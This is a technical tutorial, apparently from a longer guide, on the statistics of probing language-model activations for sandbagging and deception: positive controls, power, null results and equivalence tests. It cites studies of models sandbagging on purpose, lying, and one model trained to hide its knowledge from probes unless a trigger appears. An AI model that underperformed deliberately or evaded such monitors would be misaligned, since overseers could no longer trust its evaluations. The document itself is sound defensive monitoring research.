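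Kantamneni and colleagues could tolerate a noisy choice because they measured the final AUC on separate test sets of at least 100 examples. A researcher with no test set would have to apply the six-fold rule inside each outer training set. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for all their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B because ordinary probes did best at that layer. They acknowledge a slight leak from using test AUCs to choose some settings for probes on sparse autoencoder features, but those probes still did worse on average than logistic regression.

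### Fixing the layer and penalty in advance

The simplest way to avoid this inflation is to write down one layer, one token rule and one penalty before calculating any scores. There is then no search to correct for, and all the labels can be used to fit and test a single probe.

The chosen layer may not be the best one. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping matched pairs together in cross-validation. The best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. For deception, though, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUC of at least 0.996, so using layer 20 instead of layer 12 would barely have lowered the AUC on data like the training data.

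Choosing a poor layer can lower the score by more than selection inflates it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias on two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. In its harder setting, the best layer beat the last layer by 0.9 to 6.0 AUC points, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases. It recommends avoiding the last layer and comparing the others for each model. The early layers probably did well because individual words revealed the bias, and a sandbagging probe should not rely on such word cues.

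With 40 transcripts, searching for the best layer often raises the AUC needed for significance by more than these losses. One layer chosen in advance needs an AUC of 0.65 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. The best of 32 layers needs 0.77 if the layers are independent, and about 0.72 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The search therefore has to find a layer whose AUC is higher by roughly 0.07 to 0.12 to make up for the stricter threshold.

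The researcher could choose a layer without using the 40 transcripts by picking the one that works best on a large public dataset of instructed deception in the same model, although the best layer for sandbagging may be different. The researcher could also combine layers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) fits a ridge probe at nearly every layer and trains a logistic regression on their scores, with all penalties fixed in advance. For Llama-3.1-8B, this adds 31 weights, which is a lot to learn from 40 labels. Averaging the standardised scores from a few middle layers would avoid both choosing a single layer and learning extra weights, but layers without a signal would dilute the result.

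The researcher can still plot the AUC at every layer, as long as they label the plot exploratory and report the AUC from the layer fixed in advance as the main result. If that AUC is close to 0.5 and another layer scores 0.75, the other layer is a candidate to test on new transcripts.

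## Why a probe can miss a property that is there

If a probe on the layer fixed in advance gives an AUC near 0.5, the model may not represent sandbagging, or the probe may have missed it. Too few transcripts, the wrong layer, labels that do not match the behaviour, and several other problems can each hide a weak signal. The researcher can check for most of these.

### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a property known to be present, which the researcher probes with the same layer, token rule, penalty and number of folds. For the 40 transcripts, it could be whether the question is about biology or chemistry. If that probe also scores about 0.5, something is probably wrong with the pipeline, and the result for sandbagging means little. A score of 1.0 is less informative, because topic is much easier to detect than most behaviours. Instructed sandbagging, with 20 transcripts per class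 from the same model, would be a control closer to the behaviour being tested.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, used a positive control to study unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. The method records the model's activation at the last token of each option in a multiple-choice question. For each question the model can answer, the method subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one. Averaging these differences over questions gives a difference-in-means direction based only on comparisons within the same question. On a new question, the option that scores highest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises.

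When Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers, the method still recovered the right answer for 70% to 87% of questions. The main baseline is the score on questions whose answers the model does not know, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.40 across the same models. Guessing would pick the right option 25% of the time.

The table shows three cases, all with nested cross-validation and unstandardised activations. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes a model's activations for the knowledge to be removed.

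| Case | Recognition | Unknown questions | Positive control | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, told to deceive | 0.420 | 0.200 | 0.340 | < 0.001 |
| Model trained to sandbag | 0.891 | 0.360 | 0.881 | < 0.001 |
| Model after RMU | 0.300 | 0.339 | 0.751 | 0.086 |

After RMU, recognition was no better than on questions the model had never been able to answer. A p-value of 0.086 is weak evidence of absence by itself, but the control score was 0.751, so a broken pipeline is unlikely to explain the null result.

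Another run removed only knowledge of cybersecurity. Recognition on cybersecurity questions fell to 0.34, below the 0.42 for unknown questions. Biology and chemistry stayed above that level, at 0.68 and 0.51, so the method still worked to some extent in the same model. But they had scored 0.91 and 0.76 before the unlearning, so RMU had also weakened the signal for knowledge it was not meant to remove.

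These results support the claim that this method no longer finds the answers in the model's activations, but they don't show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights. Dingeto accepts that light further training can restore some of it, and RMU directly alters the activations the method depends on.

### The wrong scale, layer or token

The positive control for Gemma 3 scored only 0.340, so the method was barely working on that model. A few dimensions of Gemma 3's activations have very large values, and these dominated the scores. After Dingeto standardised each dimension, recognition under instructed deception rose from 0.389 to 0.735.

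A single noisy dimension can hide a signal almost completely. In an earlier example, one with a standard deviation of 10 lowered the expected AUC from 0.99 to about 0.73. With a standard deviation of 50, it would add noise of about 790 to each score, while the gap between the classes is only 16, and the AUC would fall almost to 0.5. Standardising would bring the AUC back to about 0.99.

The researcher can check for this by calculating how much of the variance in the scores comes from each dimension. If one or two account for most of it, the researcher should standardise and run the positive control again.

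The choice of layer can matter just as much. In Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto's method recovered concealed answers with an accuracy of 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, but scored close to the level for unknown questions in the early and late layers. A researcher who had chosen the last layer in advance would have found almost nothing. Running the positive control at every layer can rule out layers where the pipeline fails, without using the sandbagging labels. The control is most useful if it resembles the behaviour, since topic may be easy to detect at layers where sandbagging is not.

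The choice of token had a similar effect. Accuracy was 0.85 at the last token of each option, 0.79 for an average over the option's tokens and 0.53 at the first token. Averaging over a long transcript could lose much more. A signal in five of 500 tokens shrinks to 1% of its size in the average, while noise shared by all the tokens does not shrink. A follow-up question at the end of each new transcript would avoid this loss.

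### Equal class means

A linear probe can fail even at the right layer and token if the two classes have the same average activation. *LEACE* shows that no linear predictor can beat a constant one in that case.

Suppose the first dimension is +1 if the model believes a statement and −1 if it does not. The second is +1 if the model denies the statement and −1 if it asserts it. The model lies when it denies something it believes or asserts something it disbelieves:

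| | Activations | Average | Product of the two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | +1 |
| Honest answers | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

A linear probe can miss a property that depends on the product of two activation dimensions. If each class contains the negative of every activation in it, both class means are zero and difference-in-means gives weights of (0, 0). No other weights help, because whenever a lie scores above an honest answer, the negative of that lie scores below the negative of that answer. Every direction therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5, even when the product separates lies from honest answers perfectly.

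If the researcher used only statements that the model believes, a probe that read the second dimension alone would have an AUC of 1.0. That probe would detect denial rather than lying, and its AUC would be 0 on statements the model disbelieves.

A property that seems nonlinear may be linear under different labels. In early research on a model trained to play the board game Othello, only nonlinear probes could recover whether a square held a black or a white piece. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked if the labels were "my piece" and "their piece", relative to the player about to move. Colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, just as lying depends on both belief and assertion.

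The class means can also coincide when a model represents a property by magnitude. If the positives are split evenly between −3 and 3 on some dimension and the negatives between −1 and 1, both classes average zero, but the squared value is 9 for every positive and 1 for every negative.

Two checks need little or no fitting on the 40 transcripts. The researcher can use each activation's distance from the average of the training transcripts as a score. For lying, the researcher can also fit one probe for belief and another for assertion on larger public datasets, then multiply their centred scores. Either check gives one number per transcript, so 40 labels are enough for a rough test.

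### Mixed mechanisms and unreliable labels

The positives may include several kinds of sandbagging. Suppose ten transcripts in which the model pretends not to understand shift its activations by (3, 1), and ten in which it deliberately picks a wrong answer shift them by (−3, 1). The average shift is (0, 1), so difference-in-means finds only the part they share. If both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 within each kind, a probe along that direction has an AUC of 0.76 with unlimited data, compared with 0.99 for a separate probe on either kind. If the shifts were exactly opposite, the AUC would be 0.5.

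As a check, the researcher can sort the positive examples by mechanism and fit a separate probe for each. With ten positives per probe, the results will be very uncertain, so the researcher may need to collect more examples of one mechanism.

A related problem is that only some transcripts may contain any sign of their label. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* analyses datasets in which a share α of the texts in each class mention a demographic group, and the rest are neutral and have activations centred midway between the classes. If the texts with a mention are very far apart, the highest possible AUC is

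0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

With α = 0.3, both texts in a pair contain a mention 9% of the time and exactly one does 42% of the time. A good probe orders all of these pairs correctly and half of the remaining 49%, where neither text contains a mention, so its AUC is 0.755. The paper proves that nonlinear probes have the same limit under these assumptions, because nothing in the neutral texts indicates their label.

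Wrong labels also lower the measured AUC. To reduce them, Dingeto counted the model as knowing an answer only if it was correct in every rotation of the option order. With four options, a model that guessed at random would pass this test on average once in 256 questions, and one that always chose option A would never pass. The researcher could use a similar rule to keep only the clearest of the 40 transcripts and see whether the AUC rises.

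A probe's uncertainty can help distinguish unclear labels from a shortage of data. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, fit a distribution over classifiers instead of a single classifier. If nearly all of the classifiers give a transcript a probability of 0.5, transcripts with similar activations probably have conflicting labels. If some give 0.1 and others 0.9, there are too few similar labelled examples to decide.

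In a test on an image model, a probe gave, with high confidence, a 57% probability that an olive is a fruit, close to the 60% of people who say it is. For a made-up concept introduced with an olive in a martini glass, the probe gave a 91% probability that an olive on a tree was an example, but with low confidence. Conflicting labels among similar activations could also mean that the property is absent at that layer, so this method cannot replace checking the labels.

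### What a nonlinear probe can settle with 40 transcripts

When a linear probe finds nothing, comparing it with a more flexible probe can help show whether the property is coded nonlinearly, given enough data. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) studied whether models that process speech retain information about how something was said. At 19 layers across four models, it compared linear probes with a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The network did not meaningfully improve on the linear probes at any layer. The paper takes this as evidence that nonlinear coding did not cause the low linear scores.

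*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic regression, difference-in-means and a small network at the same layer as probes for truth in medical answers. The comparison can also show whether a probe misses the property because of the choice of linear method.

A flexible probe has far too many parameters for 40 transcripts. Keeping only ten principal components and adding their squares and pairwise products gives 65 features, enough to separate any labelling of the transcripts. Even five components, expanded the same way, give 20 features, which could separate random labels about 63% of the time.

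Searching for one useful product of two dimensions can also produce false positives. The 4,096 dimensions form about 8.4 million pairs, and with random labels dozens of their products would reach an AUC of 0.9 in one direction or the other. A product that separated the classes perfectly would be stronger evidence, because it would almost never arise by chance.

A high held-out score from a nonlinear probe is evidence that the property is there, if nested cross-validation and a permutation test cover the whole search. A score near 0.5 is very weak evidence that it is absent, because the probe probably had too little data to learn the pattern.

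Nonlinear probes can fail even with more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* simulated classes on a curved surface, where the straight-line distance available to a linear probe is shorter than the distance along the surface. A nonlinear probe could in principle use the longer distance. But when noise was spread over all dimensions, the longer distance gave essentially no advantage to the nonlinear probes or to a detector that knew the true surface.

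Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the method. It answered correctly when a trigger appeared and sandbagged otherwise, and its training penalised any sign of recognition when it sandbagged. Without the trigger, a stronger linear probe, an unsupervised direction and a nonlinear probe all scored between 0.30 and 0.35, about the same as for unknown questions. With the trigger, they scored between 0.79 and 0.85, and the model got 71% of questions right.

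The model therefore still contained the knowledge, although every probe for it failed. Without the trigger, the model also chose the right option only 11% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. To score that low, it must still have been computing the right answers somewhere. Comparing its accuracy with chance revealed this, which neither a working positive control nor a nonlinear probe would have done.

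### Whether information that only a strong probe finds is represented

When a nonlinear probe succeeds, the model may represent the property, or the probe may have computed it from other information. In the lying example, a nonlinear probe could combine belief and assertion even if the model never does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

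| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the network's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, and they recommend probes with high selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on real tags than on random ones.

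*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) rejects the distinction between finding a property and learning the task. It defines the aim of probing as estimating *mutual information*, which is how much knowing an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

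Pimentel and colleagues prove that the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. They therefore question whether probing is well founded and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. When they estimated the amount of information about parts of speech, the estimate was higher for BERT's activations than for word identity alone in only five of 11 languages.

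*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself. A complex probe can therefore have high accuracy and still get a poor score.

Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that was 74% accurate on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

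Selectivity adds little for 40 unrelated transcripts. Random labels on the training transcripts do not help predict random labels on the others, so the control AUC averages 0.5 for any probe. A control task is more useful when transcripts share some structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The paper shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, so the control probes could use position too. The real probes still had higher AUCs, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

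A null result from a linear probe can show only that the property is not easy to extract at one layer, not that the information is absent. For a monitor, this distinction matters less than whether the probe works on new transcripts.

### A probe fitted in one setting and used in another

The direction that marks a behaviour may change between settings. If instructed sandbagging shifts activations by (3, 0) and unprompted sandbagging shifts them by (0, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, a probe fitted on instructed sandbagging has an AUC of 0.98 in that setting and 0.5 on unprompted sandbagging. Fitting a new probe in the second setting can test for this. If the new probe works on held-out transcripts while the old one fails, the old probe was using the wrong direction for that setting.

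A drop in accuracy can also show that the original score was misleading. In one of Dingeto's tests, a probe identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.985 while the model was lying. Because there were two answer options, the probe could do this by detecting the model's output and picking the other option. When Dingeto fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on lies, its accuracy fell to chance.

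In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on one task and tested them on another. They first asked two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, to judge whether their own earlier responses were deceptive. They fitted difference-in-means and logistic regression probes to the activations just before each verdict, using 1,625 to 1,864 responses labelled by another model. They then tested whether the same directions were active while the models wrote deceptive responses. They averaged the activations over each response and compared pairs of responses to the same scenario, one deceptive and one not.

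The table gives results for probes fitted on prompts that showed only the final answer, without the reasoning.

| Model | Probe | AUC when judging | AUC when writing | 95th percentile of random directions when writing | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Difference-in-means | 0.923 | 0.658 | 0.728 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | Logistic regression | 0.943 | 0.685 | 0.728 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Difference-in-means | 0.947 | 0.673 | 0.822 | 0.54 |
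| GPT-OSS-20B | Logistic regression | 0.960 | 0.682 | 0.822 | 0.52 |

The AUCs for judging were similar when the reasoning was included, ranging from 0.898 to 0.976. These high scores are evidence that the method for fitting the probes works, but not that the probes work on averaged activations from a different task.

AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69 are poor evidence of a signal here, because 100 random directions often did as well. Asad and colleagues explain that a few components dominate the averaged activations, and that the largest of these tracks response length. For example, suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10 and differs by 10 between the classes, while 100 others have a standard deviation of 1 and do not differ. Without being fitted to any data, a direction with weights of equal size on all 101 components has an AUC of Φ(10/√400) = 0.69, or 0.31 with the opposite sign.

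In GPT-OSS-20B, the probes separated responses to different prompts about equally well when both had the same label, with AUCs of 0.695 and 0.671. The prompt alone could therefore account for the scores in the main test.

These directions gave no more evidence of recognition during writing than arbitrary directions did. This null result does not show that the models failed to recognise their deception as they wrote, because the random scores varied so widely that they could have hidden a real signal. Asad and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models represent recognition while writing.

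They propose drawing the random directions after *whitening* the activations, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening would lower the random direction's AUC from 0.69 to about 0.53, so a real signal would be easier to distinguish. They could not run this test because they had not stored the raw activations from writing.

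## How to state what a null result rules out

Even if the labels, layer and pipeline all pass these checks, an AUC near 0.5 may only mean the experiment was too small. A *null result* is a score that does not differ significantly from chance. It is evidence against a signal of a given size only if the experiment would probably have detected a signal that large, so the researcher has to work out what size of signal the experiment could detect, preferably before running it.

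### Power with 20 transcripts per class

*Power* is the probability of a significant result when an effect of a given size is present. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest effect for which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

With 20 transcripts per class, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a measured AUC of 0.681. If the probe's true AUC is A, then

power ≈ Φ((A − 0.681)/SE)

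where SE is the Hanley-McNeil standard error at A. For a true AUC of 0.75, the standard error is 0.078 and the power is Φ(0.88), or 81%. It falls to 59% at an AUC of 0.70, 36% at 0.65 and 18% at 0.60. The minimum detectable AUC is therefore about 0.75.

That figure is for the fitted probe, which can perform much worse than an ideal probe that uses the true difference in means. In the earlier example with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the ideal probe has an AUC of 0.998, but the probes from five-fold cross-validation have an expected AUC of only 0.69. Power is then about 54%, so nearly half of such experiments would miss a property that an ideal probe could detect almost perfectly.

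This approximation assumes that activations are Gaussian and that every fitted probe has the expected AUC. It also ignores the dependence between folds. If that dependence raises the standard error by a factor of about √2, as it did when there was no signal, power is only about 29%.

The table applies the usual standard error formula to other sample sizes. The last two columns give the AUC that an ideal probe would need for the fitted probe to reach the minimum detectable AUC.

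| Transcripts per class | Minimum detectable AUC, fitted probe | Ideal AUC, 4,096 equally noisy dimensions | Ideal AUC, 100 equally noisy dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | Above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.75 | Above 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

More transcripts both improve the probe and make the test more precise. With 40 transcripts per class instead of 20, the expected AUC in the 4,096-dimensional example rises from 0.69 to 0.75, and the AUC needed for significance falls from 0.68 to 0.63. Power rises from 54% to about 99%, or from 29% to about 83% with the larger standard error.

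Searching over layers lowers power. With 32 independent layers, the best one needs an AUC of about 0.77 to be significant, and a single layer with a true AUC of 0.75 would reach that threshold only about 40% of the time.

### How far a null result should lower the odds

A null result can occur whether or not the effect is present. Its *likelihood ratio* compares the probability of a null in the two cases:

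likelihood ratio = (1 − power)/(1 − false-positive rate)

Multiplying the odds before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. If the effect had a 50% probability beforehand, the odds are now 0.21 to 1, which is a probability of 0.21/1.21, or 17%. With the same starting odds, 30% power gives a ratio of 0.74 and a probability of 42%, and the 54% power in the 4,096-dimensional example gives a probability of about 33%.

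The starting probability of the effect also matters. A researcher who was 90% confident that the effect was present should still be 65% confident after a null at 80% power. One who started at 10% should end at about 2%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a benchmark of 520 prompts finds none. The likelihood ratio is

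(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

so from even odds, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts would be enough to halve the odds and 458 would cut them tenfold.

Kaur also points out that a high detection rate is not enough to make a negative result informative. If a test is positive 90% of the time whether or not a model is dangerous, its likelihood ratio is 1, so a negative result provides no evidence. The same applies to a probe that detects the instruction to sandbag instead of the behaviour.

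Kaur's calculation multiplies the ratios from approximately independent trials, so a second probe fitted to the same 40 transcripts does not count as a new trial.

The formula for a null uses only the fact that the result was not significant, but the measured AUC contains more information. With 20 transcripts per class, a measured AUC of 0.52 is about 60 times as likely under a true AUC of 0.5 as under one of 0.75. A measured AUC of 0.66 is also a null result, but it is nearly three times as likely under 0.75 as under 0.5. Reporting both as "no significant signal" would hide that the first result favours 0.5 and the second favours 0.75.

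### Planting a signal of known size

Power formulas make assumptions about noise that may not hold for real activations. The researcher can avoid most of them by adding a known signal to the activations and measuring how often the pipeline detects it:

1. Shuffle the labels of the 40 transcripts within folds, so that they no longer correspond to the behaviour.
2. Choose a direction u of length 1 and a size a, and add au to every activation that now has a positive label.
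3. Run the whole pipeline, including any standardisation, any search over layers or penalties, and the significance test.
4. Repeat this several hundred times with new shuffles. The share of significant results is the power at size a.
5. Increase a until the share reaches 80%. This is the minimum detectable shift.

The researcher should also run the procedure with a = 0. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share means the test is invalid.

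The minimum detectable shift can depend on the direction in which the researcher shifts the activations. A random direction lies mostly outside the few directions along which activations vary strongly, so a probe that takes variance into account may detect a random shift much more easily than a realistic one. A better choice is the difference in means for instructed sandbagging, calculated from separate transcripts of the same model. The researcher can then scale this difference down and report the minimum detectable shift as a share of its original size. If the pipeline detects 80% of shifts at half strength, a null result is evidence against a signal of at least that strength in a similar direction.

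The result is probably optimistic, because the planted shift is identical in every positive transcript, whereas a real behaviour varies. The method also can't reveal wrong labels or a badly chosen token, because the shift is added after the transcripts are labelled and the token is chosen.

A planted signal can test other measurements too. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for directions along which a model's loss is unusually flat. The loss grows with the square of the distance moved along an ordinary direction (an exponent of 2) and with a higher exponent along a flat one. Before measuring the directions of interest, Nadaf required the method to return an exponent above 3 for an artificial direction built to have an exponent of 4. It returned 4.00, and the directions of interest then all had exponents of about 2. The test with the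 planted direction ruled out the possibility that this null came from a broken method that always returned 2.

Nadaf also simulated the main statistics beforehand, with and without a known effect. One simulation led Nadaf to change the main measure in the experiments that would have counted answers a judge model scored below 30 out of 100. The judge gave more than four fifths of one model's answers either 20 or 30, so small changes in its scoring could change the count a great deal. Nadaf used the average score instead because it was more reliable.

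### Learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how a probe's held-out score changes with the number of training examples. A score that is still rising suggests a shortage of data. One that stays at chance while a comparable positive control rises is some evidence against a signal that the probe could use. The steps are:

1. Set aside some transcripts for testing.
2. From the rest, draw many random training sets at each of several sizes.
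3. Fit the probe on each set with the same settings, and average the test AUCs at each size.
4. Do the same for a positive control.

For the 4,096-dimensional example, the Gaussian model predicts the following curve:

| Training transcripts per class | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AUC | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

With 40 transcripts, the researcher would see only the first three points. They differ by 0.09, about one standard error, so the measured curve could easily look flat.

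Extending a curve beyond the data can give a prediction that is too low or too high. From the first three points above, a researcher might expect a gain of 0.05 per doubling and predict an AUC of 0.84 at 128 transcripts per class, but the model gives 0.90. The prediction would have been too high in a study of how sound affects listeners by Zhang and Yao (2026), *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*. They took models that predict emotional responses from one collection of recordings, applied them to another, and measured how much of the lost accuracy the models recovered with labels from the new collection. Fifty labels recovered 50% of the loss and 100 recovered 64%. Another gain of 14 points would have given 78% at 200 labels, but the measured figure was 69%.

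Zhang and Yao found no method that closed the gap in predicting listeners' physiological responses, but they did not measure a learning curve for those predictions. They therefore report that they failed to recover the information and do not claim that it is absent.

A small pilot study can also help to plan a larger one. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives a procedure for comparing two probing set-ups, such as probes on two different models:

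1. Run both on the pilot data and calculate the difference between their scores.
2. Put half of that difference into a generalisation bound, a formula that limits how far a score on the training data can differ from the true one, and solve for the number of training examples.
3. Add the validation and test data. If the training, validation and test sets have sizes in the ratio η:1:1, the total is (1 + 2/η) times the training set.

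If the bound requires 800 training examples and the ratio is 8:1:1, the total would be 1,000. The procedure uses half the difference because the better set-up will still score higher if each score is within that distance of its true value.

After a null result, the pilot difference is close to zero, so it can't be used to calculate a sample size. *On the data requirements of probing* warns that the comparison may have collapsed in this case. The researcher can instead calculate the sample size from the smallest difference that would matter. The smallest detectable difference usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many examples.

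### A failed probe and a better test

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, read descriptions of small graphs and chose one of two opening moves. A probe had to identify which of six candidates was the second state on the rejected path, using the activation just before the answer. An attempt counted as a success only if the probe was right for both versions of a matched pair of graphs, so random guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

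Sion preregistered the test and ran it once on 293 sealed pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of them, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 3.8%. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

The sample was larger than the preregistered minimum, but the probe represented each candidate by the embeddings of its name, without any context, and could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. The null result therefore provided little evidence about rejected paths.

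Using activations from the places where the model read the names raised the success rate to about 69%. But only two states were possible at that step, one on each path, so a decoder could succeed by finding the chosen state and picking the other. A control that did this succeeded on 82% of pairs.

Sion then built pairs of graphs that differed in which of two branches on the rejected path led to a reward. The model's choice and the activations for the two candidates stayed the same. A decoder given only this information would have to give the same answer for both graphs, so it could be right only half the time.

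The first version of the new test counted a pair as a success if both answers were right, and set chance at 25%. Sion simulated a probe that had no information but always gave opposite answers for the two graphs. It got both answers right in half the pairs, and every simulation came out significant. Before collecting the new activations, Sion switched to accuracy on single graphs, for which chance is 50%.

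In the first run, accuracy was 47.9%. But in a positive control, where the probe had to identify a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates, accuracy was 39.9%, far below the required 80%. Sion classed the main result as inconclusive. In a follow-up at a better layer, the control's accuracy rose from 39.4% with about 218 training graphs to 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852, which showed that the control needed more data.

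With a still larger training set, this control reached 88.6% accuracy, and a second control, for the branch on the chosen path, reached 75.6%. Accuracy for the rejected path was 52.1% (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%, p = 0.18, based on 141 groups of related graphs).

This null is much more informative than the first. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2 points, so the test had roughly 80% power to detect a true accuracy of 55.5%. The result is strong evidence against a signal as easy to read as the one for the chosen path. The test could easily have missed a signal that raises accuracy by only 2 points, and Sion does not treat the result as proof of absence. The null also applies to only one prompt order. When the rules that differed came before the candidates' names, accuracy was 70.3%.

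Sion considered a confirmatory test with about 600 groups but decided not to run it. Sion estimated that the test would have only 35% power if the true advantage was 2 points. With a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5%, a null result would have lowered the probability of that effect only from 50% to 40%.

### Testing for equivalence

To claim that any signal is too small to matter, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit fixed in advance. For a probe, it works like this:

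1. Before fitting anything, choose the lowest AUC that would matter, such as 0.60, and write down why.
2. Run the experiment and add 1.645 standard errors to the measured AUC, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit.
3. If this limit is below 0.60, conclude that the probe's AUC is too low to matter. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, even if the measured AUC is exactly 0.5.

If effects in both directions matter, the whole interval has to lie inside a band around zero. Choosing the band after seeing the interval would defeat the purpose, because the test always succeeds if the band is wide enough.

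With 20 transcripts per class, a measured AUC of 0.50 has an upper confidence limit of 0.50 + 1.645 × 0.092 = 0.65, so the test cannot rule out a true AUC of 0.60. Ruling it out would take 46 transcripts per class if the measured AUC were exactly 0.50, and about 104 per class for an 80% chance of success when the true AUC is 0.50.

Success would still show only that the fitted probe is weak. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 104 transcripts per class, a fitted AUC of 0.60 corresponds to an ideal AUC of about 0.91. With 100 equally noisy dimensions, the same fitted AUC corresponds to an ideal AUC of about 0.71.

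Nadaf's persona study shows how easily an equivalence result can depend on the unit of analysis. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as reckless medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf tested whether removing one direction from a model's weights could reduce this general tendency more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf edited the weights instead of fitting a classifier, but the statistical question was the same.

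The edit had the opposite pattern. The measure of misalignment fell by 0.233 and the measure of portrayal by 0.460. Nadaf had set a band of ±0.4 standard deviations for the difference between the two drops. The 95% interval for this difference was −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. On these figures, the result was a *bounded absence*, meaning any difference was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

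But these calculations treated every row of test data as independent. The 195 rows for misalignment came from only 75 prompts, and the 120 rows for portrayal came from 24 items in five versions each. When Nadaf used prompts as the unit, as in most of the study, the interval extended below the band and the minimum detectable effect exceeded 0.4. Scaling by the square root of the ratio of sample sizes would put the minimum detectable effect at roughly 0.335 × √(195/75) = 0.54. Nadaf therefore withdrew the claim of a bounded absence and kept only the finding that the edit had no significant selective effect.

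The interval extended below the band, into the range where the edit harms portrayal more than it reduces misalignment. A one-sided test to rule out the useful effect, a larger drop in misalignment than in portrayal, might still have succeeded, but Nadaf had not specified one in advance.

The same correction could be large for the sandbagging probe. If the 40 transcripts are ten questions in four versions each, there may be as few as ten independent units, and the minimum detectable effect could be about twice what the usual formula gives.

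### Writing the result down

A report of a null result should name the layer, the token position, the type of probe, the number of independent transcripts and the size of effect that the experiment could detect. If the positive control failed, the report should call the result inconclusive. Even if it passed, "the model does not represent sandbagging" would be too broad. With invented results for the 40 transcripts, each from a different question, a suitable sentence would be:

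> A difference-in-means probe fitted on 20 sandbagging and 20 honest transcripts, using layer-20 activations averaged over the response, had a cross-validated AUC of 0.52 (permutation p = 0.4). The same pipeline detected 80% of planted shifts half as large as the shift from instructed sandbagging. This is evidence against a similar linear signal of at least that strength at this layer and position, but not against a weaker one.
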